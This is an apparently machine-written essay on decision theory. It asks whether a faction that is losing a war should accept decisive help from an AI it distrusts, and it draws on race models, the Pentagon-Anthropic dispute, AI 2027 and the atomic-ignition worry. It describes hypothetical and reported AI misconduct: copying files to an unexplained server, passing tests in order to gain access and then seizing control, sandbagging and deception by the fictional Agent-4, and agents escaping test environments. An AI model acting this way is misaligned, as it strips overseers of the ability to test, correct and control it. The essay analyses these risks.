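# Weighing a near-certain human threat against the uncertain risk of accepting help from a distrusted AI

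## The choice and the terms needed to describe it

A group losing a war to a human enemy may one day get an offer of help from an AI it has reason to distrust. The group will very probably lose if it refuses and probably win if it accepts, but accepting may give the AI a position from which nobody can remove it. This choice is a problem for both decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

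Writers on international relations have discussed a peacetime version of this problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers for states racing to build AI far more capable than people: a rival may overtake them, the race may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. In the case treated here, the war has already begun, so the choice requires weighing defeat by the rival against loss of control to the AI.

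In a hypothetical case, a government's army has been retreating for eight months and has about six weeks of shells left. Its general staff puts the enemy's chance of winning at 90%. The government runs an AI system that plans supply convoys and guards its computer networks. The system sends the defence minister a plan to disable the enemy's air defences, radio links and fuel pumps within a day, if the minister gives it access to the army's networks and stops requiring an officer to approve each step. The government's engineers are uneasy because two months earlier they found that the system had copied files to a server it had no obvious reason to use. They could neither confirm nor refute the explanation it gave.

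### The terms

The government is the *faction*, the group that must accept or refuse the AI's help. A faction could also be an army or one side in a civil war. The result will also affect the enemy's civilians and people in neutral countries, who have no say in the decision.

*Decisive help* is help large enough to turn a probable defeat into a probable victory. The plan above is decisive if it lowers the rival's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.1. Faster translation of intercepted messages might lower that chance only to 0.85, which is not decisive, and a faction would lose little by refusing it.

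A *misaligned AI* is one whose aims conflict with those of the people it works for, so that it would take power from them if it could. Newspapers use the word more loosely. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz apply it to AI agents that break free of their constraints and complete their tasks in ways at odds with human intentions. The narrower sense matters here because it excludes plain error, such as bombing the wrong bridge after misreading a map. An AI that wins the war and then changes the passwords to lock out the generals is misaligned in this sense.

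An *AI takeover* is an AI gaining power over people that they cannot take back. An AI that controls the weapons and the power stations, and keeps copies of itself where nobody can find them, has taken over, but one that locks the general staff out for an afternoon until technicians cut the power has not. A misaligned AI may never get the opportunity to take over, so the probability that it is misaligned and the probability that it would succeed need separate estimates.

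Occupation by an enemy and permanent rule by a machine are very different outcomes, and comparing them takes a common scale. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the lights of whoever is choosing. The zero point and the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature, and only the relative distances between outcomes carry information. In the worked example that runs through the following sections, victory with humans in control has utility 1 and AI takeover has utility 0. Defeat by the rival lies somewhere between. If the loss from defeat is a share L of the loss from takeover, defeat has utility 1 − L, and with L = 0.2 that comes to 0.8. (Plenty of people facing occupation would reject that figure at once. It is only a starting point.)

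The *expected value* of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. Suppose the government must evacuate 1,000 people from a town. The coast road saves all of them with probability 0.6 and otherwise none; the mountain path saves 500 for certain. If utility is the number of people saved, the road has an expected value of 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 and the path 500, so the road is better, although no evacuation by road would save exactly 600 people. Now suppose the minister thinks saving the first 500 people matters more than saving the other 500, and assigns a utility of 0 to saving no one, 0.7 to saving 500 and 1 to saving everyone. The path then has an expected value of 0.7 and the road 0.6, so the path is better, even though the probabilities and the numbers saved are unchanged. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still choose differently because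 their utilities differ.

If takeover were impossible, the same arithmetic would make the minister's decision easy. Refusing the AI's help would have an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, and accepting it 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98. The possibility of takeover makes the decision harder, and including it requires three more numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the AI is misaligned | 0.3 |
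| kA | Chance that a misaligned AI achieves takeover if the faction accepts its help | 0.5 |
| kR | Chance that a misaligned AI achieves takeover if the faction refuses | 0.2 |
| dA | Chance that the rival wins, absent AI takeover, if the faction accepts | 0.1 |
| dR | Chance that the rival wins, absent AI takeover, if the faction refuses | 0.9 |
| L | Loss from defeat by the rival, as a share of the loss from AI takeover | 0.2 |

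These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. kR is above zero because a government that refuses the AI's help still has the AI on its servers.

The probabilities in the table have different kinds of support, though they look alike. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where the decision-maker knows the odds, from *uncertainty*, where he does not. Drawing from an urn with 30 black balls and 70 white ones is a risk. It becomes a case of uncertainty if the mix of black and white is unknown. A gambler could then still put the probability of black at 0.3, but he would have no grounds for preferring that number to 0.6.

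The minister's problem has some of each. The general staff's 0.9 is less secure than the odds of a draw from a known urn, but it rests on shell stocks, casualty returns and the record of earlier campaigns. The 0.3 for misalignment rests on much less, since there is no list of past AI systems whose real aims were later established. Expected value is calculated the same way whether a probability is a guess or a measured frequency. Decision theorists use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where the available evidence does not support any single set of probabilities. A later section covers deep uncertainty and its decision rules.

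### Why testing may not settle the suspicion

Testing the AI before trusting it may not reveal whether it is misaligned. One would expect good behaviour under test from an AI with good aims, but also from a misaligned AI that wants access and expects to get it by behaving well. Suppose there are 100 systems like the government's, 30 of them misaligned, and all 100 pass a test. The misaligned share of the systems that passed is still 30 in 100. A test helps the engineers distinguish the two kinds of system only to the extent that misaligned systems fail it more often than the others do, and a capable misaligned system that can recognise a test has good reason to pass it.

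A test also differs from the real thing in the one respect that matters most. The engineers can build a mock army network and watch what the AI does in it, but they cannot let it have a real army with nobody able to intervene and then take the army back if the result is bad. An AI that would seize power only when it could keep it will show nothing until then. (It need not be scheming all along, either. Its designers may simply never have seen how it behaves with that much power, and nor has anyone else.)

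Bad signs are ambiguous too. The copied files might be the first step of an escape, or a sensible backup by a system that noticed missiles falling near its data centre. Rendall and colleagues complain that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often off target. Aims are harder to assess because, unlike capabilities, they need not show up in performance. An estimate of p should take account of incidents such as those of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, but the minister cannot infer this system's aims from them. The engineers might discover them with more months and better instruments, but the government has only six weeks of shells.

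### The NSA and Mythos

No public record shows a government facing this choice in full. The nearest real case began as a contract dispute. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude, the American company Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply chain risk. That label allows the department to keep a company's products out of its own and its contractors' systems.

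In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 19 April Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two sources, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and attacks foreign networks, is part of the department that was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered the country.

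In August, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gave a fuller account. Officials said the NSA had permission to use Mythos on an "experimental" basis. It was testing the US military's network defences and looking for weak points in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One senior official who had recently left government said that stopping would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". But the NSA's access was patchy. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that in June parts of the agency lost access to a later version of the model.

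The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the limits the company set on the use of its models, not over misalignment, so this was not a case of a government taking help from an AI that it believed to be misaligned. Emails that a court released in July, which Constantin (2026) discusses in *Anthropic*, show the two sides fighting over those limits. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the same reason on television on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do".

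The court rulings dealt somewhat more with the model's own behaviour. In August a federal judge in California ruled one version of the designation unlawful because it retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the evidence that the majority found reasonable: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would break its terms of use, and the department feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of a mission. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court gave weight to Anthropic's ability to influence the model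 through training and updates. The court did not need to find hostile intent, only that Claude could be a risk. The department therefore feared that Claude might stop helping when soldiers needed it, or that Anthropic might alter it, whereas the minister in the scenario fears that the system will help successfully and then not give back control.

The litigation was still open in late November. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a 20 October brief in which 17 former officials asked the appeals court to reconsider, citing Mythos as their example of what the country loses by shutting Anthropic out. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government asked the full court on 18 November to refuse.

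The case does show how strongly a rival weighs on such decisions. "Unilateral disarmament" describes the danger of refusing and leaves out any danger of accepting. President Trump reasoned the same way in September. Sanger and Volz report that when a reporter asked whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he had none, and worried instead about the country's position if it did not "win AI". But the United States was not losing. American experts in the Times report put China perhaps six months or less behind in advanced models, a much less desperate position than that of a country whose general staff gives the enemy nine chances in ten of winning.

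### The committee in *AI 2027*

In the fictional case, unlike the Mythos affair, the AI really is misaligned. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it races a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, to build AI that speeds up AI research. Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes on the scenario, outlines the crisis. In September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 running at fifty times human speed. Probes, which detect patterns in a model's internal activity, pick up signs of deception and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The story leaks to the press, and in October a committee of government officials and company executives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or pause, with DeepCent close behind.

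There are two endings. In the "race" ending, according to the notes, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 then builds its successor to serve Agent-4's aims, and humanity eventually dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, according to the summary in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

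Like the minister, the committee has suspicious evidence, a rival close by, and an AI whose work seems too valuable to give up. But DeepCent threatens to overtake OpenBrain, not to occupy the country, and Agent-4 is already at work, so the committee must decide whether to stop using it. More important for anyone drawing a lesson from the story, Agent-4 is misaligned in both endings. The story shows the harm that wrongly accepting an AI's help might do, but it never considers a wrong refusal, in which the committee shuts down a trustworthy AI and DeepCent wins as a result. The minister has to allow for both mistakes, because with p at 0.3 the AI is more likely than not to be trustworthy.

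## How to set up the comparison and find the break-even probability

The defence minister has at least three options besides accepting or rejecting the plan on his desk, and he should list them before he compares any numbers.

### The options

He can accept the plan as written, or refuse it and fight on. He can delay, and spend some of his six weeks having the engineers trace the copied files. He can accept part of the help, for instance by letting the system attack the enemy's radio links while officers still approve each step. Or he can settle with the enemy, giving up territory to end the war.

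Leaving out the last three usually makes accepting more likely. If the only alternative to the plan is a war that the general staff expects to lose nine times in ten, almost any plan looks good. The omission can also lead to too much caution. A minister who thinks the system is probably misaligned may refuse all its help, when a little supervised help would have served him better than either full acceptance or full refusal.

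Each of the three has a drawback. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models states racing to deploy AI that can do all human mental work. It starts from the standard economic theory of investment, in which waiting to make an irreversible decision is worth more the more harm a mistake would do. But waiting is worth less when a rival gains by moving first, and the minister has fewer shells every week. Partial help may not be decisive, because a system that waits for signatures may be too slow to knock out the air defences in a day.

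A settlement works only if the enemy is willing to sign it and keep it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that states could enforce through devices built into AI chips. They point out that a state lagging in an AI race could offer the leader concessions to join such an agreement. A losing government would also have to make concessions, but it might get better terms than its military position suggests. An AI takeover would hurt the enemy too, so the enemy has some reason to keep the government from accepting the plan.

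### The values of accepting and refusing

The two extreme options are the easiest to model. Suppose the minister accepts. Takeover, with utility 0, then happens with probability p·kA, since the system must be misaligned and must also succeed. With the remaining probability, 1 − p·kA, people stay in control and the war decides the outcome. The enemy then wins with probability dA, an outcome with utility 1 − L, and otherwise the government wins, with utility 1. The war on its own is therefore worth dA(1 − L) + (1 − dA), which simplifies to 1 − dA·L. Multiplying this by the chance that people stay in control gives:

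Value of accepting = (1 − p·kA)(1 − dA·L)

Refusing leads to the same three outcomes with different probabilities:

Value of refusing = (1 − p·kR)(1 − dR·L)

With the starting numbers, accepting is worth (1 − 0.15)(1 − 0.02) = 0.833 and refusing is worth (1 − 0.06)(1 − 0.18) = 0.771, so accepting is the better choice.

| | Takeover (utility 0) | Defeat (utility 0.8) | Victory (utility 1) | Expected value |
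|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.150 | 0.085 | 0.765 | 0.833 |
| Refuse | 0.060 | 0.846 | 0.094 | 0.771 |

Accepting raises the chance of takeover by 9 percentage points and lowers the chance of defeat by 76. With L at 0.2, takeover is five times as bad as defeat, so the added risk of takeover is equivalent to 45 points of defeat, which is less than the 76 points the minister avoids by accepting. In general, accepting is better whenever L times the fall in the chance of defeat exceeds the rise in the chance of takeover. With p at 0.3, this holds for any L above 0.09 / 0.761, or about 0.12.

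The winning option still carries a 15% chance that an AI takes power permanently. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the worked example, that tolerance follows from the inputs, mainly from L. A minister who finds a 15% risk intolerable probably does not believe that defeat is a fifth as bad as takeover.

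### The break-even probability

The minister knows p less well than most of the other numbers, so it helps to ask how high p could go before the answer changed. Let a stand for 1 − dA·L, the value of the war with the AI's help, and r for 1 − dR·L, its value without. Accepting and refusing are equally good when

(1 − p·kA)·a = (1 − p·kR)·r

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives a − r = p(kA·a − kR·r), and so

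Break-even p = (a − r) / (kA·a − kR·r)

With the starting numbers, a is 0.98 and r is 0.82, so the break-even probability is 0.16 / (0.49 − 0.164), or about 0.49. The minister's 0.3 is well below that. If one engineer says 0.2 and another says 0.4, he can decide before they agree, because both figures lead to the same choice.

A simpler rule covers the extreme case in which refusing means certain defeat, accepting means certain victory, and refusing eliminates the risk of AI takeover. Then dR is 1, while dA and kR are 0. Accepting is worth 1 − p·kA and refusing is worth 1 − L, so the faction should accept only if p·kA, the chance of takeover, is below L. If defeat is a fifth as bad as takeover, the faction should tolerate a takeover risk of up to 20%.

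Economists have applied a rule of the same form to society as a whole. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares welfare in a world without transformative AI to (1 − p) times welfare in a world with it, where p is the chance that a misaligned AI causes immediate extinction. The break-even p is the share of the AI world's welfare that society would lose by forgoing the technology. This share corresponds to L, and it rises with the economic growth that AI would bring.

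For the minister, with kA at 0.5 and L at 0.2, the simple rule puts the break-even p at 0.4 instead of 0.49. It overstates the benefit of the help, which does not turn certain defeat into certain victory, and the safety of refusal, which does not remove the danger from the AI. These errors partly offset each other, but the second is larger here, so the simple rule is too cautious.

The full formula gives very different answers as L changes and the other inputs stay at their starting values.

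| L | Break-even p | Better option at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | Refuse |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | Refuse |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | Accept |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | Accept |
| 0.5 | None | Accept |

At L = 0.5 the formula gives a break-even p of 1.10. Since a probability can't exceed 1, accepting is better at every p. Even if the minister is certain that the system is misaligned, accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and refusing is worth 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. If the government accepts, there is a 50% chance that the system fails to take over, in which case the government very probably wins the war. If it refuses, there is still a 20% chance of takeover and, if there is no takeover, a 90% chance of a defeat that is half as bad as takeover. The break-even p reaches 1 when L is about 0.45. Above that value of L, evidence about the AI's aims could change the decision only if it also changed kA or one of the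 other inputs.

Some models set L at its maximum. Aarne and Petrie give losing an AI race a utility of 0, the same as catastrophe. They acknowledge that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs, and add that a more realistic value would make breaking an agreement and racing somewhat more tempting. For the minister, a lower L has the opposite effect and weakens the case for the risky option. A state that races may still lose, so a milder defeat makes racing less risky. In the minister's war, a milder defeat instead makes refusing the AI's help less harmful, because defeat comes mostly from refusing.

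### Pricing the other three options

The same method can value the options that the two formulas leave out. The extra numbers below are illustrations, like the starting values.

Suppose the enemy will sign a settlement that brings a share S of the loss from takeover. The AI stays on the government's servers, as it does under refusal, so settling is worth 0.94 × (1 − S). This beats accepting the AI's help, which is worth 0.833, whenever S is below about 0.11. Defeat brings 0.2 of the loss from takeover, so the minister should prefer any reliable settlement that brings up to 57% of the loss from defeat, even though accepting help beats fighting on without it by a comfortable margin.

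Next, suppose officers keep their power of approval, which lowers the chance that a misaligned system takes over from 0.5 to 0.25 but slows the attack so much that the enemy's chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.3. This partial help is worth (1 − 0.075)(1 − 0.06) = 0.87, again better than accepting everything. If suspicion is higher, at p = 0.6, full acceptance is worth 0.69, refusal 0.72 and partial help 0.80, so a minister who considered only full acceptance and refusal would refuse and miss the best choice.

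Aarne and Petrie found a similar gap in their own model, where a high enough chance of catastrophe deters a state from racing no matter how likely it is to win. They call this "obviously unrealistic" because a state almost sure of winning could give up part of its lead to make catastrophe less likely.

Delay is worth something only if the minister might learn something that changes his decision. Suppose two more weeks of work would expose half of all misaligned systems and never misidentify a sound one. This assumption is generous, because a capable system might easily pass a test. The engineers then expose the system with probability 0.15, and he refuses, which is worth 0.656 now that he is sure of its aims. Otherwise the probability of misalignment falls from 0.3 to about 0.18, and he accepts with more confidence. If the two weeks do not weaken his military position, delay is worth 0.858,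 compared with 0.833 for accepting at once. The advantage disappears once the lost time raises the enemy's chance of winning after a late acceptance from 0.1 to about 0.26.

### Racing or pausing: the closest published model

The closest published match to these formulas concerns a different choice, whether states should race to build superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. For each state, a race can end in a safe win, worth 1; a safe loss, in which the rival wins without disaster, worth 1 − W; or a catastrophe, worth −C.

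W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1, the winner takes everything, so a safe loss is worth nothing. C is the cost of losing control of the AI, relative to the value of a safe win. Unlike in an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, C can exceed the value of winning. The safety level s is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. Roussel and colleagues base the implied 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers.

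The odds of winning also depend on two more variables. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much that head start matters. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the two are level. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. In these formulas one side always wins, and a higher σ only reduces the effect of speed and head starts, although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

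From these they derive the cost of catastrophe at which pausing becomes the better reply. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, a state should pause when:

- the rival pauses and C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1
- the rival races and C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

In this example, two states are evenly matched, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and s = 0.85 for a racer. B is then 1.5, so racing against a pausing rival multiplies the odds of winning by about 4.5 and raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The following results also account for the 15% risk that a racing winner loses control.

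| State's choice | Rival's choice | Safe win | Safe loss | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Race | Pause | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Pause | Race | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Race | Race | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points. Pausing is therefore better if a catastrophe is more than 19.5 / 12.3, or about 1.6, times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 24.3 points but the chance of catastrophe by only 2.74 points, because the rival will probably win and may itself lose control. Pausing is then better only if a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. When this ratio, C, is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state should do whatever it expects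 the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this region "Trust".

Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a racer's extra speed then improves its odds less. Being behind raises them. A state with a one-in-ten chance of winning, the same odds the general staff gives the government, should pause against a racing rival only if C is at least about 17. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that laboratory participants who were lagging were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. However, they may simply have hated losing, whereas the state in the model is maximising its expected value.

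### What carries over to accepting help

The rule for weighing the two dangers applies unchanged to the race model. There, defeat is worse than a safe win by W, and catastrophe is worse by 1 + C, so L is W / (1 + C). The thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 correspond to L of about 0.39 and 0.10. At the worked example's L of 0.2, an evenly matched state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Racing, like accepting help, raises the chance of the worst outcome but lowers the chance of defeat, and in both models the cautious side can still win.

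Other features of the race model do not fit the minister's case. In the model, the rival can cause the catastrophe, so a state that pauses is still at risk from a reckless rival. In the worked example, the only AI that might take over is the government's own. A pausing state that wins the race is perfectly safe in the model, whereas a government that refuses help still has a suspect system on its servers. The 15% risk for a racing winner is a general estimate for technology that nobody has built yet. The minister's chance of takeover after accepting is also 15%, by coincidence, but it is p times kA for one particular system. Evidence about that system, such as the copied files, should change it.

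### Risks that cancel out

An earlier model uses a different assumption about who bears the risk, and its result is starker. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose a fixed amount c, which represents all the shared dangers of haste.

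When the rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If c is below 2.4, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is above 2.4, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration. When the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect the choice and accelerating is always the best reply. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pausing state that wins the race avoids catastrophe, so there is a threshold even when the rival accelerates, though a high one.

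Tan finds a similar cancellation in a model where timing matters. Both players suffer the harm from a catastrophe no matter who deploys first, so the harm drops out of the condition that determines when they deploy, and making the catastrophe worse does not slow them down. But in another RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root finds that adding cumulative risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. The cancellation therefore depends on how a model assigns the risk and does not hold for races in general.

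The minister's formulas behave the same way if kA equals kR. The factors 1 − p·kA and 1 − p·kR then cancel, so the comparison depends only on the war, and accepting is better however probable misalignment is. The AI danger counts against accepting only to the extent that refusing would reduce it. With the starting values, refusing would reduce it, because kA is two and a half times kR.

### Limits of the model

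The formulas describe a single decision, but the help might come in stages. A minister could give the system access to one enemy radio network and watch what it did before giving it more. kA can't represent this because it is a single number covering everything after acceptance. In Abraham and colleagues' model, when countries choose again in every round until one of them succeeds, cautious development becomes easier to sustain if it brings large benefits in the meantime and each country can punish the other for speeding up. The minister would be less able to punish the system, because a successful takeover would end his power to choose.

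The model also includes only one AI. If the enemy has a suspect system of its own, an enemy victory might lead to an AI takeover too, and defeat would be worth less than 1 − L. The model also uses a single chance of defeat, dA, for both a sound system and a misaligned one that fails to take over, although the misaligned one might have sabotaged the army.

Finally, the 0.1 for dA assumes that the enemy fights on as before, but an enemy that learned of the plan might bomb the data centre, turn to an AI of its own or offer terms. Models in which rivals react to each other show how much this can matter. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms has technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the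 firms find out slowly enough, there are equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour) in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm doubts strongly enough that its rival is rational, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms can change speed at any moment, both restraint and all-out racing are equilibria at intermediate levels of risk.

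A government and an enemy that each had a suspect AI could be in the same position. The outcome would depend on what each expected of the other and how quickly each could check. The two formulas cannot predict that outcome, so the minister has to judge the enemy's likely response himself and adjust dA and dR before using the formulas.

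## How to value defeat by a rival against an AI takeover

In 1942 some of the physicists working towards the first atomic bomb wondered whether it might set fire to the air. Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing more heat until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in a 1959 magazine article that Compton thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" (quoted by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

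Compton still let the work continue, so he must have thought some level of risk acceptable. Accounts of that level differ. According to Philip Ball's article in Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would proceed only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. In Horgan's version, Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. That number is a ninth as large, and it is an estimate of the risk rather than a limit on it. Both accounts could be true, since a risk of one in three million is within the limit, but someone may have garbled a number.

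Buck's article is itself doubtful evidence. Ball notes that many of Compton's quotes in it match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe told Horgan that he worked through the problem in 1942, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer, but that Compton never saw his calculations. (Ball dates Oppenheimer's trip to Compton to July 1943.)

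In a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin found that heated air would always lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could replace it, even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Bethe later said that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities". The three physicists were slightly less absolute and recommended further work, because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The figure of three in a million may never have come from a real calculation.

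We can still infer values from the threshold. Under the simplest rule in the previous section, a faction should accept only if the risk of catastrophe is below L, so a threshold of three in a million implies an L of about 0.000003. That makes the end of mankind about 330,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. With that L, the defence minister should accept the AI's help only if p is below about eight in a million.

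That rule assumes that Germany would certainly have won without the American bomb. If Compton put the chance of that victory at only one in a hundred, his threshold implies an L of 0.0003, still far below 0.12, the value above which the minister should accept when p is 0.3. L depends on how many people each disaster would harm, and for how long, so a value this small need not be callous towards the victims of Nazism.

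### Counting people and years

Suppose the minister's country has 20 million citizens, in a world of 8 billion people. In an AI takeover, everyone would lose everything of value. In a defeat by the rival, each of the country's leaders would lose 90% of what makes life worth living, since the enemy would jail, exile or shoot them. Each ordinary citizen would lose 20%, and people elsewhere would lose nothing. All of these numbers are illustrative.

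| Whose losses count | L if both disasters last equally long | L if defeat lasts 30 years and takeover 300 |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The citizens | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Everyone | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

Duration makes no difference for the leaders if they have about 30 years left to live and count only their own lives, but it reduces L tenfold for the citizens once they count their descendants. The starting value of 0.2 therefore assumes that only the citizens matter and that an occupation would last as long as an AI's rule. 300 years may be far too short an estimate for the AI's rule, because people by definition cannot reverse an AI takeover.

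At p = 0.3, accepting is better for the leaders in both columns, for the citizens only if the two disasters last equally long, and for humanity in neither. A minister who consults his own fears will get the leaders' answer, and he may sincerely believe that it is the country's. (Whose losses ought to count is a moral question for a later section. Compton once asked General Groves, the head of the bomb project, whether he put American welfare above mankind's, according to CERN Courier.)

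Zero is too low a loss for people elsewhere if the enemy would go on to conquer its neighbours. But if each subjugated person loses 20%, the enemy would have to subjugate about 60% of humanity before L for everyone reached 0.12, even if its rule lasted as long as an AI's.

### Red or dead

During the Cold War, many people in the West thought the Soviet Union might come to dominate the world, and they argued over whether it was better to be "red or dead". The philosopher Bertrand Russell held that communist domination would be a lesser evil than human extinction if those were the only choices. *The Quick and the Dead*, an article from the time, described him as one of several influential Europeans who would accept disarmament by the West alone, and even surrender, to avoid annihilation.

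The American philosopher Sidney Hook disputed this in *The New Leader*, which printed his exchange with Russell in July 1958. Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 84936* (2004) lists Russell's piece as "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's as "Bertrand Russell Retreats". Hook (1962) later warned that the West might end up both communist and dead, and called it "patently absurd" to think that nuclear war and surrender were the only alternatives, since the balance of terror might hold until both sides disarmed under controls.

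That objection concerns the list of options, while Hook's remarks on resistance bear more directly on L because they concern how long defeat would last. Resistance to Hitler had benefited from countries that were still free or still fighting him. Hook argued that no such countries would remain after a Soviet victory, and that the regime would set up its own false underground to trap real opponents. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could order any community to surrender its resistance fighters or be destroyed. If he was right, defeat might last as long as a takeover, and the first column of the table would be the better guide.

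In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), McMahan took Russell's side and compared the two outcomes for each group of people. He thought it "absurdly narrow" to ask only whether one would personally rather die, and still too narrow to ask what was best for one's own country.

He argued that nuclear war would be worse for Americans and their allies than Soviet rule, because it would probably kill most of them, whereas most people under Soviet rule found life worth living. Anyone who preferred death to Soviet rule could still choose to die, but a war would kill people whatever they preferred. Survivors would lose their freedom anyway, because any government that emerged after the war would be authoritarian. People in neutral countries would face at least fallout and upheaval, while for many of them life in a Soviet-dominated world might be no worse than it already was.

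McMahan gave the most attention to future generations, whom war might prevent from existing. An opponent could reply that people who never exist lose nothing, whereas people born under tyranny do. McMahan answered with the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that a Soviet victory would change who met whom and when they had children, so eventually nobody alive would have existed without it. If those people had lives worth living, they could not complain that the victory had made them worse off. The reason for sparing future people Soviet rule must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it does not depend on anyone being made worse off. In impersonal terms, McMahan argued, it matters more that people exist than that they live free of a domination that "could not be expected to last forever".

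He also argued that creating a person whose life will be wretched harms that person, so creating a person whose life will be good must benefit them. Anyone who accepts a duty to benefit people then has some reason to ensure that future generations exist. This is the most disputable step. A minister who rejects it can still count the losses of the 8 billion people alive now, but he has less reason to add the loss of the generations who would have lived in later centuries.

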